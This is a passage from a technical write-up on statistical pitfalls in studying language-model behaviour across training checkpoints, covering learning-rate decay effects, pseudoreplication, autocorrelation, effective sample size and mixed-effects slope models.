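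In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by starting from a setup like Kaplan's and correcting one thing at a time. They estimated the exponent a in N* ∝ C^a, where C is the computing budget and N* is the model size that gives the lowest loss at that budget. The table shows their results on one of two corpora, with the growth in model size that each exponent implies.

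| Setup | Exponent a | Growth in best model size for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Counting the cost of the last layer | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| No decay, optimizer tuned for each size | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

Matching the decay to the length of each run barely changed the exponent. In the last setup, they used no decay and still obtained Hoffmann's result after choosing the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size. Decay did lower the loss substantially, though, and it still helped in their larger runs.

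These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. The best model size for a budget is the one with the lowest loss, so if decay lowers the loss of all the candidates by similar amounts, the same size remains best. Similarly, Hägele and colleagues say that one can find the right ratio of tokens to parameters with a constant rate, but needs decay to see how good the resulting models are.

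Porian and colleagues' work is also encouraging for anyone using checkpoints. Except in the matched-decay setup, they trained each model size once and took its loss at many points along the way, so the exponent of 0.497 comes from mid-run measurements. These measurements were comparable because the learning rate was constant after warmup. In an ordinary cosine run, the learning rate has decayed further at each checkpoint, and this result doesn't justify ignoring that decay.

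*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the older explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to early losses from runs that had not converged. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, list learning-rate decay among the main causes that Porian and colleagues identified, although correcting for decay had the smallest effect. Choshen and colleagues found that mid-run checkpoints improve forecasts of loss despite the schedule.

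### Formulas that include the schedule

A researcher who knows the schedule can try to calculate its effect. Tissue and colleagues propose the formula

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

where L(s) is the validation loss after s steps and L₀ is the floor that it approaches. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, η₁ + η₂ + … + η_s, and roughly measures how far the parameters have moved. A and α determine how quickly the loss falls as they move. S₂ measures how much the rate has decayed, and C converts that into a reduction in loss.

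S₂ takes two lines to calculate:

m_i = λ·m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

S₂ = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s

Here m_i is a running total of past drops in the learning rate, starting from zero, and the factor λ gives older drops less weight. The authors set λ to 0.999, so a drop goes on lowering the loss over roughly the next thousand steps. They included this delayed effect because, when they lowered the learning rate and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate started rising. If the rate never changes, S₂ is zero and the formula becomes an ordinary power law in the number of steps.

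They fitted the formula to two 20,000-step runs of a model with 594 million parameters, one with a constant learning rate and one with cosine decay. The formula then predicted the full loss curves of 60,000-step runs under schedules not used in the fitting, with a mean error of about 0.2 percent. The fitted values are A = 0.429, α = 0.55 and C = 0.411, with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. With these values, a slow decay to zero lowers the loss by about 0.08, almost as much as extending a constant-rate run from 20,000 to 60,000 steps, which lowers it by about 0.09.

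The batches held 4 million tokens, so 40 billion tokens is 10,000 steps. With a cosine decay to zero, the formula gives a loss of 2.92 at the 40-billion-token checkpoint of a 160-billion-token run and 2.98 at the end of a 40-billion-token run, so the checkpoint is better than the complete run. The order reverses at ten times the length, where the formula gives 2.70 for the 400-billion-token checkpoint of a 1.6-trillion-token run and 2.67 for a complete 400-billion-token run. From 40 billion to 400 billion tokens, the loss falls by 0.22 for the checkpoints and 0.31 for the complete runs, so a trend fitted to the checkpoints would be too flat.

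The reversal happens because the model improves a great deal as its weights move early in training, and a full cosine decay to zero roughly halves the distance they move in a given number of steps. Tissue and colleagues also found that a constant rate gave lower loss than cosine decay in short runs and higher loss in long ones. A peak of 0.0002 is probably low for such large batches and so few steps, and with a higher peak the complete run would come out ahead after fewer steps. Even so, it is unsafe to assume that a mid-run checkpoint always underestimates a finished model.

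Luo and colleagues use a more detailed formula for the effect of decay:

L(t) = L₀ + A·(S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − LD(t)

LD(t) = B · Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k) · G(η_k^(−γ)·S_k(t)), summed over k = 1 to t

G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^(−β)

They count steps t from the end of warmup. S_W is the sum of the learning rates during warmup and S₁(t) is the sum since then, while L₀, A and α mean the same as before. LD(t) is the total reduction in loss due to decay. Each step k contributes the drop in the learning rate at that step, η_(k−1) − η_k, with η₀ equal to the peak rate. The effect of each drop builds up gradually. S_k(t) is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t, which measures how much training has followed the drop, and G rises from 0 toward 1 as that sum grows. C and β set how fast G rises, γ lets the speed depend on the learning rate after the drop, and B converts the result into loss. In Tissue's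 formula, the effect of a drop approaches its limit exponentially. Luo and colleagues found that the effect keeps growing slowly for much longer, so a power law fits better.

They fitted both formulas on three runs, with constant, cosine and two-stage schedules, then compared the predictions on other schedules and on runs three times as long. For models of 25, 100 and 400 million parameters, the mean absolute error was 0.0039, 0.0038 and 0.0053 with their formula, and 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071 with Tissue's. Final losses in three runs that differed only in seed had a standard deviation of about 0.001, so both formulas are close to the best achievable accuracy. Both are less accurate for very long runs and high peak learning rates.

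The main difficulty for studies of behavior is that both formulas predict loss, while other scores may not follow loss. Luo and colleagues compared a cosine schedule with one they had optimized using their formula. The optimized schedule raised accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, from 46.54 to 48.71 percent, but accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was almost unchanged, going from 65.13 to 65.07 percent. Hägele and colleagues found that ending a cosine decay at zero instead of a tenth of the peak learning rate improved the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model but lowered its average benchmark score from 46.26 to 45.88.

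Trying S₁ and S₂ as separate predictors of a behavior score would require runs with different schedules, like those both groups used to fit their formulas. Along a single cosine run, both grow steadily from the first step to the last, so a regression would have trouble telling their effects apart.

### Ways to remove the effect, and what they cost

The easiest solution is to use only checkpoints from a constant-rate phase. They all have the same learning rate, so decay cannot create a trend among them. However, none of them is a finished model, and their scores will usually be lower than a finished model's. Tissue and colleagues also found that decay lowers the loss more in larger models, so constant-rate checkpoints understate the advantage of size. A sensible precaution for researchers who can train models is to repeat the analysis with decay. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model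 Scaling Laws* (2025) used a constant rate in its main experiments and repeated the analysis with decay.

A more thorough method is to start a separate branch of training at each checkpoint, lower the learning rate to zero over a short stretch, and test the result. Hägele and colleagues found that when the decay makes up 10 to 20 percent of all steps, the final loss matches that of a full cosine run of the same length. In a 200,000-step run, 5 percent was nearly enough. Benchmark results were also close. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.20 with a constant rate and a linear decay, against 46.26 with cosine. Scores jumped on some benchmarks when the decay began, but not on others. At 8 billion parameters, they could do only a short run, so the method has less support at that scale.

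Branching takes much less compute than training a new model for every length. Hägele and colleagues estimate that it would have cut the compute for Hoffmann's main set of models from 5.6 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²³ operations. An outside researcher would still need a lot of compute. For decay to make up a fifth of the finished run, each branch needs a quarter as many tokens as the checkpoint has already had. In a run as long as Pythia's, finishing all 143 evenly spaced checkpoints would take as much compute as 18 complete runs. Finishing only eight of them, spaced logarithmically up to step 128,000, would take about 45 percent of the compute for one run. The researcher also needs the training data and preferably the optimizer's saved state, which developers do not always publish.

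Averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints takes almost no compute. If the model is fluctuating around a minimum of the loss, the averaged parameters should be closer to that minimum than most of the individual checkpoints are. This reduces how much the fluctuation worsens performance, whereas averaging the checkpoints' scores only makes the measurement steadier.

Hägele and colleagues averaged parameters within windows of 500 steps and tried combining neighboring windows. With a constant learning rate, averaging lowered the loss considerably, but not as far as actually decaying the rate. With cosine decay, it brought mid-run models close to the loss of shorter runs that had finished their schedules, which is the correction a study of checkpoints needs. The method worked best with windows of at most 2,500 steps, or 256 million tokens. Neighboring Pythia checkpoints are much farther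 apart, at 2.1 billion tokens, so the model may change too much between them for averaging to help. Researchers who want to average public checkpoints should first check that doing so lowers the loss.

Another option for comparing runs is to match checkpoints by the fraction of the schedule completed. Two cosine runs that are both a quarter finished have learning rates at the same fraction of their peaks. All Pythia sizes train for the same number of steps, so matching their checkpoints by step also matches them by fraction. But the Pythia and OLMo 3 7B runs differ so much in length that checkpoints matched by fraction have trained on different numbers of tokens. Matching by fraction also can't correct a trend within one run, because no two of its checkpoints are at the same fraction.

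### When the data change along with the learning rate

Developers often change the training data during the same phase in which they lower the learning rate; Hägele and colleagues mention Llama 3 as an example. They do this so that the model trains on the best data last, while it is settling into its final state. For a researcher, this means that two possible causes of a trend begin and grow together. Halfway through such a phase, the model has trained on half of the new data and the learning rate has gone through a good part of its decay.

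OLMo 2, for example, gained a lot on *How2Everything* during mid-training. The new data are the obvious explanation, but if the learning rate also fell during that stage, its decay may have caused some of the gain. Comparing the scores before and after isn't enough to tell how much.

Separating the causes takes four models that all start from the same checkpoint:

| | Rate stays high | Rate decays |
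|---|---|---|
| Old data | A | B |
| New data | C | D |

B minus A is the effect of decay on the old data, and C minus A is the effect of the new data at a high rate. D minus A is the combined effect, which may not equal the sum of the two because small updates may change what a model learns from the new data. A released run usually provides only checkpoints like A, from the end of pretraining, and D, from the end of mid-training.

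None of the remedies supplies all the missing models. Constant-rate checkpoints stop at A. Weight averaging during mid-training blends models that differ in how much new data and decay they have had. Matching by the fraction of the schedule adds a problem, because if every model in a size suite switches data at the same fraction, all of them will show the same change at the same place, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The two loss formulas assume that the data stay the same. Tissue and colleagues defend this assumption for continued pretraining by arguing that raising the learning rate again changes the loss much more than a shift in data does. That may be true of loss, but a few billion tokens of conversations could change how a model treats its users while hardly affecting its average loss on web text.

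Branched decay comes closest, because a branch that keeps the old data is model B. Comparing B with D shows what the new data added while the learning rate was falling. Testing whether the new data would have had the same effect at a high rate also requires C, which means another training run. This matters for sycophancy, which rose in some of Huang and Cai's lineages when new data came in during mid-training. From the released checkpoints alone, researchers can tell that such a rise happened during mid-training, but not whether keeping the old data or keeping the learning rate high would have prevented it.

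## How many independent observations a series of checkpoints contains

Checkpoints from one training run are not independent. Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints may contain no more information about a run's average score than four independent measurements would. An ordinary significance test assumes that every score is independent, so it will probably give a tiny p-value if the score still rises across those checkpoints after a researcher has allowed for the learning-rate schedule.

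### Pseudo-replication

The standard account of this mistake is Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984), which defines pseudoreplication as testing for a treatment's effect when the treatment was not repeated or the repetitions are not statistically independent. In one example, a researcher tests whether depth affects how fast maple leaves rot on a lake bottom. The researcher leaves eight bags of leaves at one spot 1 meter deep and eight at one spot 10 meters deep, collects them after a month, and finds a significant difference. This is good evidence that the two spots differ, but not that depth matters, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

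A training run is like a spot in the lake, and its checkpoints are like the bags. A significant difference between 154 checkpoints from a run on filtered text and 154 from a run on unfiltered text shows that the two runs differ, but two runs on the same text might have differed too.

Collecting more samples makes the mistake worse. Hurlbert imagines a field whose two halves have slightly different densities of beetles, 52 and 50 per square meter. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then tests for a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. The chance of wrongly blaming the herbicide is 6 percent with three samples from each half, 42 percent with 100, and 88 percent with 300. Extra samples make it easier to detect the difference that was already there, which the researcher mistakes for an effect of the herbicide. If the researcher instead sprays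 small plots chosen at random from the whole field, the chance stays at 5 percent however many plots there are.

Of the 101 field experiments in Hurlbert's survey that used significance tests, 48 percent had this flaw. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, put the share at more than half in some areas of biology. Repeated measurement over time is a common cause. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of ten rats that take a balance test on three consecutive days, which produces 30 scores from only ten rats.

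Hurlbert accepted that experiments on whole lakes are hard to replicate, and that a single treated lake may be the best option available. He objected to significance tests that make the results of such studies look more rigorous than they are. Likewise, a careful description of a single training run of a large language model can be valuable even though it supports no p-value about the training recipe. Ecologists have since complained that reviewers are too quick to allege pseudoreplication, as the title of *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn* suggests.

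### Why neighboring checkpoints are alike

Between step 40,000 and step 41,000, a training run makes 1,000 small updates to the model's parameters, so most of what was unusual about the model at the earlier step is still there at the later one. If a score was above its long-term trend at step 40,000, it will probably still be above it at step 41,000. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, a correlation between measurements that are close together in time.

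The simplest description is a first-order model. Let d_t be the score's deviation from its trend at checkpoint t. Then

d_(t+1) = ρ·d_t + e_t

where ρ is the fraction of the deviation that remains at the next checkpoint and e_t is a new, independent disturbance. The correlation between checkpoints k places apart is ρ^k. With ρ = 0.95, it is still 0.60 at ten places and falls to 0.08 only at fifty.

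Training produces this pattern even in the earlier one-parameter model with learning rate η and curvature h. Each step multiplies the parameter's distance from its best value by 1 − ηh, so after 1,000 steps (1 − ηh)^1000 of that distance remains. This is practically none of it if ηh is 0.01, but 95 percent if ηh is 0.00005. Since a real network has directions of high and low curvature, a behavior score may well have both a fast fluctuation that vanishes between checkpoints and a slow one that lasts for dozens of them.

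### Where the error comes from

| Source of error | What a repetition would change | Do more checkpoints from the same run reduce it? | What does reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The sample of questions | No, if every checkpoint answers the same ones | More questions |
| Fluctuation between checkpoints | The exact step at which training is measured | Yes, but slowly if neighbors are alike | Checkpoints spread over a longer stretch |
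| Seed and data order | Initial parameters and the order of the text | No | More runs of the same recipe |
| Recipe | Architecture, data or developer | No | Runs with other recipes |

If the thousand questions used to test every checkpoint happen to be harder than is typical of their kind, every checkpoint's score will be too low by about the same amount, and so will the average. This error is easy to overlook because a thousand questions at 143 checkpoints yield 143,000 answers. Drawing new questions for each checkpoint would let the error average out, but it would also add differences between question sets to every comparison of checkpoints. For studying change, it is therefore usually better to keep the same questions.

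Comparing checkpoints on the same questions still leaves some error, because a checkpoint may happen to do well on that particular set. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on half of the test questions in each of 75 fine-tuning runs and compared it with the final checkpoint. The selected checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 percentage points on those questions but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so almost all of its apparent advantage was luck. A behavior that seems to peak in the middle of a run should therefore be checked on questions that weren't used to find the peak.

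The study by Chang and colleagues is also a good example of how to count independent observations. They evaluated 1,038 checkpoints and split the questions in 200 ways for each run, which gives many comparisons. For the confidence intervals, they averaged the splits within each run and then resampled the 24 recipes, keeping together runs that differed only in seed. Even 24 may be too high a count because, as they caution, recipes with the same model family or dataset could still depend on one another.

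Lineages that branch from one pretraining run share the chance effects of its seed and data order. Three assistants that developers post-trained from OLMo 3 7B are therefore not three independent examples of how pretraining affects behavior.

### One run of 143 checkpoints

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would estimate a quantity as precisely as the correlated ones do. Take the average of n scores that vary around a constant level with variance σ² and follow the first-order model. The variance of the average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, divided by n²:

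Var(mean) = (σ²/n²) · Σ_i Σ_j ρ^|i−j|

If the scores were independent, only the n terms with i = j would remain, and the result would be the familiar σ²/n. Here each distance k contributes another 2(n − k) terms equal to ρ^k, which gives

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2·Σ (1 − k/n)·ρ^k], summed over k = 1 to n − 1

In a long series, k/n is close to zero for all the terms that matter. The sum then becomes ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …, which equals ρ/(1 − ρ), and the bracket becomes (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Setting the variance equal to σ²/n_eff gives

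n_eff = n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With 143 checkpoints and an illustrative ρ of 0.95, the effective number of independent observations is 143 × 0.05/1.95, or about 3.7. Keeping the k/n terms gives 4.2. Treating the checkpoints as independent would give a standard error about a sixth of the right size.

Saving checkpoints more often would not increase the effective sample size. With one every 500 steps there would be 286, but the correlation between neighbors would rise to √0.95, or 0.975, and the formula would again give 3.7. Researchers can also save computing time by evaluating fewer checkpoints. If they measure only every tenth one, neighbors have a correlation of 0.60, and 14 checkpoints have an effective sample size of 3.5. The other 129 evaluations would have added almost nothing to the estimate of this run's average level.

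The usual way to estimate ρ is to subtract a smooth trend from the scores and correlate each remainder with the next. This can badly overstate the effective sample size if the score has both fast and slow fluctuations. Suppose half of the variance is new noise at every checkpoint and the other half is a slow fluctuation with ρ = 0.95. The correlation between neighbors is then only 0.475, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 51. The correct figure is about 7, because the slow fluctuation takes many more checkpoints to average out than the noise does. It is safer to also check the correlations between remainders 5, 10 and 20 checkpoints apart. A flexible trend line makes the remainders look more independent than they are, because it absorbs slow fluctuations.

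### Five runs of 154 checkpoints

An effective sample size of 3.7 applies to the average of that one run, and other runs of the same recipe might settle at a different level. To estimate the recipe's average, take R runs with m checkpoints each. Let τ² be the variance between runs and σ² now the variance between checkpoints within a run. If the fluctuations within a run are independent, the earlier formula for the variance of an average, without its term for test questions, becomes

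Var(mean) = τ²/R + σ²/(R·m)

The intraclass correlation r is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs, τ²/(τ² + σ²). It is also the correlation between two checkpoints of the same run when the runs are a random sample. Writing the variance in terms of r and dividing the total variance by it gives

n_eff = R·m / [1 + (m − 1)·r]

Five runs of 154 checkpoints provide 770 scores. If r is 0.9, again for illustration, the effective sample size is 770/(1 + 153 × 0.9), or about 5.6. One checkpoint from each run would give 5. As the number of checkpoints per run grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of runs divided by r, which here is 5.56. Starting from one checkpoint per run, adding a sixth run with a single checkpoint would therefore increase the effective sample size more than adding the other 765 scores. Autocorrelation within runs would lower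 the total slightly. For a single run of 154 checkpoints, the effective sample size is 1.1.

Even the figure of 5.6 independent observations slightly overstates the precision, because the researcher has to estimate the variance between runs from only five runs. That leaves four degrees of freedom, so a 95 percent confidence interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Hurlbert similarly points out that taking several samples from one experimental unit makes the measurement of that unit more precise but adds no degrees of freedom to the test. He advises averaging the samples and analyzing a single number for each unit.

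### Why a slope needs its own calculation

Most trend studies estimate how fast a behavior changes, and neither formula applies to a slope. An average weights every checkpoint equally, but a fitted slope weights late checkpoints positively and early ones negatively, so an error that raises all of a run's scores by the same amount doesn't change the slope.

High intraclass correlation may therefore be harmless. If five runs start at very different levels and rise in parallel, r is high but every run gives the same slope. A low r can also hide large differences in slope. If one run's score rises from 40 to 60 while another's falls from 60 to 40, their averages are equal, so r is about zero and the formula counts nearly every checkpoint as an independent observation, even though the scores move in opposite directions. The uncertainty in an estimated slope depends on how much slopes vary from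 run to run, which r doesn't measure.

Within one run, a slow fluctuation can look like a trend. For a straight line fitted to 143 evenly spaced checkpoints with ρ = 0.95, the variance of the slope is about 24 times what it would be with independent errors, compared with 34 times for the average. A standard error corrected for this still applies only to the trend of that run. The simplest remedy, as Hurlbert advises, is to fit one slope per run and treat the slopes as the data. Statistical models that allow for the dependence between checkpoints can also estimate the slopes for all the runs together.

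The choice of test questions also affects a slope, and adding checkpoints can't correct this. If a test happens to include many questions that models learn to answer late in training, every run's scores will rise more steeply at the end than they would on another test of the same ability.

### When two scores drift together

Autocorrelation causes even more trouble when a researcher compares two quantities, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated across checkpoints, even if they have no connection to each other. Suppose a model's scores for sycophancy and memorization both rise during training. If a steady rise accounts for 80 percent of the variance in each score, their correlation will be about 0.8 even if the fluctuations around the two rises are unrelated. A test that counted 143 checkpoints as independent would give a t statistic of about 16,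 far beyond any usual threshold for significance.

Two unrelated series can appear correlated even without a shared direction. The statistician Udny Yule called these "nonsense correlations" in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations Between Time-Series?* (1926). Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, credits him with showing by simulation that the correlation between certain wandering series does not seem to settle at any value as they get longer, even when the series are independent. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold took up the problem in economics in 1974, and Peter Phillips worked out the mathematics in 1986.

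Two independent random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a new random step, can have a large positive or negative correlation by chance. Each walk spends long stretches above its average and long stretches below it. Because each has only a few such stretches, they may happen to coincide or alternate. A longer series mostly has longer stretches rather than more of them, so extra data don't bring the correlation toward zero.

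Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs for each combination of model and task (90 in all). During fine-tuning, accuracy on the training examples tends to rise above accuracy on held-out ones. The researchers wanted to know whether this gap grows along with differences in how individual examples affect the model. For each of 128 fixed training examples, they calculated how strongly the loss depends on each of a set of parameters and converted the results to proportions. They then measured how much these proportions differ between examples. Both the gap and this measure tend to rise during fine-tuning, so a raw correlation between them is weak evidence that they are related.

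The correlation was calculated separately within each run and every run was given equal weight, so the runs rather than the checkpoints were treated as the replicates. The analysis was then repeated after subtracting a fitted time trend from both series (detrending), and again using changes over one epoch, a single pass through the training data.

| What they correlated within each run | Mean correlation | Runs with a positive correlation, out of 90 |
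|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.841 | 90 |
| Remainders after a linear trend | 0.772 | 89 |
| Remainders after a quadratic trend | 0.468 | 82 |
| Remainders after a logarithmic trend | 0.435 | 79 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.587 | 85 |

The correlation is positive in all 90 runs in the first row. This rules out independent random walks, which would give positive correlations in some runs and negative ones in others. However, a shared upward drift would also produce a positive correlation in every run, so the lower rows account for this by removing a trend over time. Removing a curved trend eliminates about half of the original correlation, so a straight line was clearly not enough to remove the effect of time, but a connection remains in most runs.

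Working with changes between checkpoints protects against random walks better than detrending does. Subtracting each value from the next leaves only the independent steps, while detrending can leave much of the wandering in place. Neither method rules out a common cause that acts at particular moments, such as a drop in the learning rate that affects both quantities at once. The 90 runs are also not fully independent tests, since the five runs in each of the 18 combinations share a pretrained model and task.

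An experiment can test for a causal connection more directly than any of these corrections. On a synthetic task, Li and colleagues made the sizes of different examples' gradients more alike during training. Doing this from the start hardly changed the accuracy gap, but starting once the model had reached 87.5 percent accuracy on its training data shrank the gap by a median of 11.8 percentage points. This supports a causal connection, although in a follow-up with five runs, most of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the training examples, so the treatment may have worked mainly by making the model fit its training data more slowly.

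### Late checkpoints as a cheap gauge of noise

Training several runs to measure the variation between them is often too expensive, so the variation between late checkpoints of a single run would be a useful substitute. The case for this substitute comes from twenty 1-billion-parameter runs that Heineman and colleagues trained for *Signal and Noise*, ten with different initializations and ten with different data orders. They averaged each run's score over its last 20 checkpoints to reduce the effect of fluctuation between checkpoints, then calculated the standard deviation of these averages within each group of ten. They compared this with the standard deviation of the last 20 checkpoints within a run, dividing both by the average score to put all benchmarks on one scale.

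The R² values of 0.82 and 0.86 mentioned earlier come from comparing these spreads across benchmarks. The spread of the late checkpoints correlated more strongly with fluctuation over the whole run, with an R² of 0.95.

A plausible reason is that some benchmarks are sensitive to any small change in a model. On a test with few questions, or with many on which the model is nearly undecided, a slight change in the parameters will flip several answers. It hardly matters whether the change comes from another thousand updates or from a different seed. If so, a researcher can learn how sensitive a benchmark is from the late checkpoints of a single run.

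Dividing by the average score probably accounts for some of the agreement too. A fluctuation of half a point is 1 percent of an average score of 50 but 25 percent of an average score of 2, so a benchmark with very low scores will look noisy on both measures. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, relative noise ranged from 0.004 on PIQA to 0.539 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. R² could remain high across such a wide range even if runs differed by twice as much as checkpoints on one benchmark and by half as much on another.

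Late checkpoints from the same run are still not independent runs. Their scores all fluctuate around that run's level, and can't show how far that level is from the one another seed would have reached. Heineman and colleagues acknowledge that averaging checkpoints reduces only one of many sources of noise. A researcher could use a family with repeated runs, such as PolyPythias, to estimate the ratio of variation between runs to variation between late checkpoints for a particular behavior, then apply that ratio to a larger model with only one run. This assumes that the ratio is the same at both sizes, which is uncertain but better than assuming that it equals one.

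Heineman and colleagues calculate how many late checkpoints are enough to estimate the standard deviation of their scores, assuming the scores are independent and normally distributed. They require a 95 percent probability that the measured standard deviation is within 100 percent of the true one, and conclude that this takes nine checkpoints. The requirement is loose, because any estimate from zero to double the true value meets it, and by the inequality they give, two checkpoints would be enough.

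They then check the result on the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. They treat the standard deviation of all 30 scores as the true value and draw random subsets of 5, 10 or 20 to see how often a subset's standard deviation comes close to it. This can't detect autocorrelation, because random subsets ignore the order of the checkpoints.

If late checkpoints resemble their neighbors, their spread understates the real fluctuation. With ρ = 0.95, the spread of five consecutive checkpoints would typically be only about 30 percent of the true standard deviation, and the spread of 30 checkpoints would be about 60 percent. This may matter little for ranking benchmarks by noise, as long as autocorrelation is similar on all of them, but it matters much more when the spread is used as an error bar.

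The check does show that the other assumption, that scores are normally distributed, fails for MMLU. If scores were independent and normally distributed, a subset of five should come within 20 percent of the true standard deviation about 42 percent of the time. Most benchmarks are near that figure, but for MMLU the reported figure is zero, even with ten checkpoints. A single aberrant checkpoint would explain this. If one score out of 30 caused nearly all of the spread, the standard deviation would be far too small in subsets that missed it and far too large in subsets that included it. A random subset of five misses a particular checkpoint 83 percent of the time, and exactly 83 percent of the MMLU subsets met the looser requirement. Plotting the 30 scores in order would show both such an outlier and any slow drift, and it takes no additional computing.

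## Fitting a trend to repeated measurements of the same run

The simplest sound way to estimate a recipe's trend from several runs is to fit one slope per run and analyze the slopes. More elaborate methods help when runs differ in size, length or number of checkpoints, but on balanced data they should give nearly the same answer.

### One slope per run

Suppose five training runs differ only in seed, and a researcher measures how often the model sides with a mistaken user at the same 30 checkpoints in each run. The runs have about the same average rate. A line fitted to each run's rates against the logarithm of training tokens gives slopes of 6, 1, 4, −2 and 3 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens.

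The slopes have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 3.05, so the standard error of the mean is 3.05/√5, or 1.36. With five runs, a 95 percent interval again extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from −1.4 to 6.2. The recipe may make the behavior more common, but these runs don't establish that it does.

A researcher who pools the 150 checkpoints and treats them as independent will be much more confident. If the rates scatter around a common line with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and log tokens have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the slope is

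4.3/(0.6·√150) = 0.59

and the interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.5, well above zero.

Both calculations give a slope of 2.4, but their intervals include different sources of variation. The pooled interval includes only the scatter of checkpoints around the line, so at best it describes the average trend of these five runs. The wider interval also includes variation between seeds. The slopes of these five runs range from −2 to 6, so another five seeds could have given a considerably different average. With 300 checkpoints per run, the pooled interval would shrink to between 2.0 and 2.8, while the wider one would hardly change. Nine runs with the same mean and spread of slopes would be enough to bring the wider interval's lower end above zero.

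The method requires a line that describes each run reasonably well, fitted over the same range of tokens in every run. If the trend bends, two runs with identical curves will have different slopes when fitted over different ranges. When the trend bends, the researcher can replace the slope with another single number, such as the change in score between two fixed token counts, and analyze those numbers in the same way.

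### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model estimates the average trend and the differences between runs together. For run r at checkpoint t, let y_rt be the score and x_rt the logarithm of the tokens, measured from its average. The model is

y_rt = (β₀ + a_r) + (β₁ + b_r)·x_rt + e_rt

e_rt = ρ·e_r(t−1) + u_rt

Here β₀ and β₁ are the level and slope of a typical run. The random intercept a_r is how far run r lies above or below that level, and the random slope b_r is how much steeper or flatter its trend is. The model treats a_r and b_r as draws from normal distributions with standard deviations τ_a and τ_b. The second line is the same first-order autocorrelation model as before, with u_rt as the new disturbance. It assumes that checkpoints are evenly spaced. If they are unevenly spaced, such as at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, the correlation should instead fall with the number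 of tokens between them.

With R runs measured at the same token counts, the variance of the estimated average slope is

Var(β₁) = (τ_b² + ω²)/R

where ω² is the error variance of a single run's fitted slope. In the example, rates scatter around each run's own line by about 4.0 points, so if the residuals are independent, ω is 4.0/(0.6·√30), or 1.2. The variance of the five slopes was 9.3, of which ω² accounts for about 1.5 and real differences between runs for the other 7.8. More checkpoints can reduce only the 1.5. Autocorrelation would make ω² larger and τ_b² smaller, but their sum would still be 9.3, so an analysis of the five slopes gives the same interval whether or not the researcher has modeled autocorrelation correctly.

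Many published analyses include only a random intercept, which amounts to assuming that every run has the same slope. In the example the runs have equal average rates, so adding a random intercept changes nothing and the interval is again 1.3 to 3.5. A run with an unusually steep slope lies below the common line early in training and above it late. Once the model has accounted for the run's level, two of its checkpoints i and j still have a covariance of

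τ_b²·(x_i − x̄)·(x_j − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of x over the run. This is positive for two late checkpoints and negative for an early one and a late one. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, derive a general version of this result. Giving each group of observations its own intercept removes the dependence within the group only if whatever the observations share affects all of them equally. A difference in slope affects the first and last checkpoints most.

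With few runs, even the right model can give too narrow an interval. Standard maximum likelihood divides the sum of the squared deviations of the five slopes by five instead of four, which lowers the standard error to 1.22. If the software then uses 1.96 standard errors, the interval extends from just above zero to 4.8, and the trend appears significant. Restricted maximum likelihood corrects the variance, and a t distribution with four degrees of freedom corrects the multiplier. The software may also estimate τ_b as zero because five runs provide little information about it, which leaves a model with only a random intercept.

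### Separating tokens, model size and test questions

In a size suite, tokens and model size each need their own coefficient:

y_rt = β₀ + β_T·x_rt + β_N·z_r + a_r + b_r·x_rt + e_rt

where z_r is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters in run r. β_T describes a tenfold increase in tokens at a fixed size, and β_N a tenfold increase in size at a fixed number of tokens. A further term in x_rt·z_r lets larger models change faster or slower than small ones.

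Researchers often use training compute as the only predictor. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of the other two logarithms plus a constant, and a single slope forces their effects to be equal. Suppose a score rises by 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens and by 8 per tenfold increase in size. If tokens and size vary equally in the data, the fitted slope for compute will be 5, which is too high for tokens and too low for size. Adding more early checkpoints from the same models would spread out the token counts and pull the slope toward 2.

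The precision of β_N depends on the number of runs. Pythia's original suite has one run at each of eight model sizes, so a line fitted across sizes leaves six degrees of freedom, however many of the 154 checkpoints the researcher measures. With only one run per size, the researcher also can't tell whether a model lies off the line because of its seed or because the true relation with size is curved.

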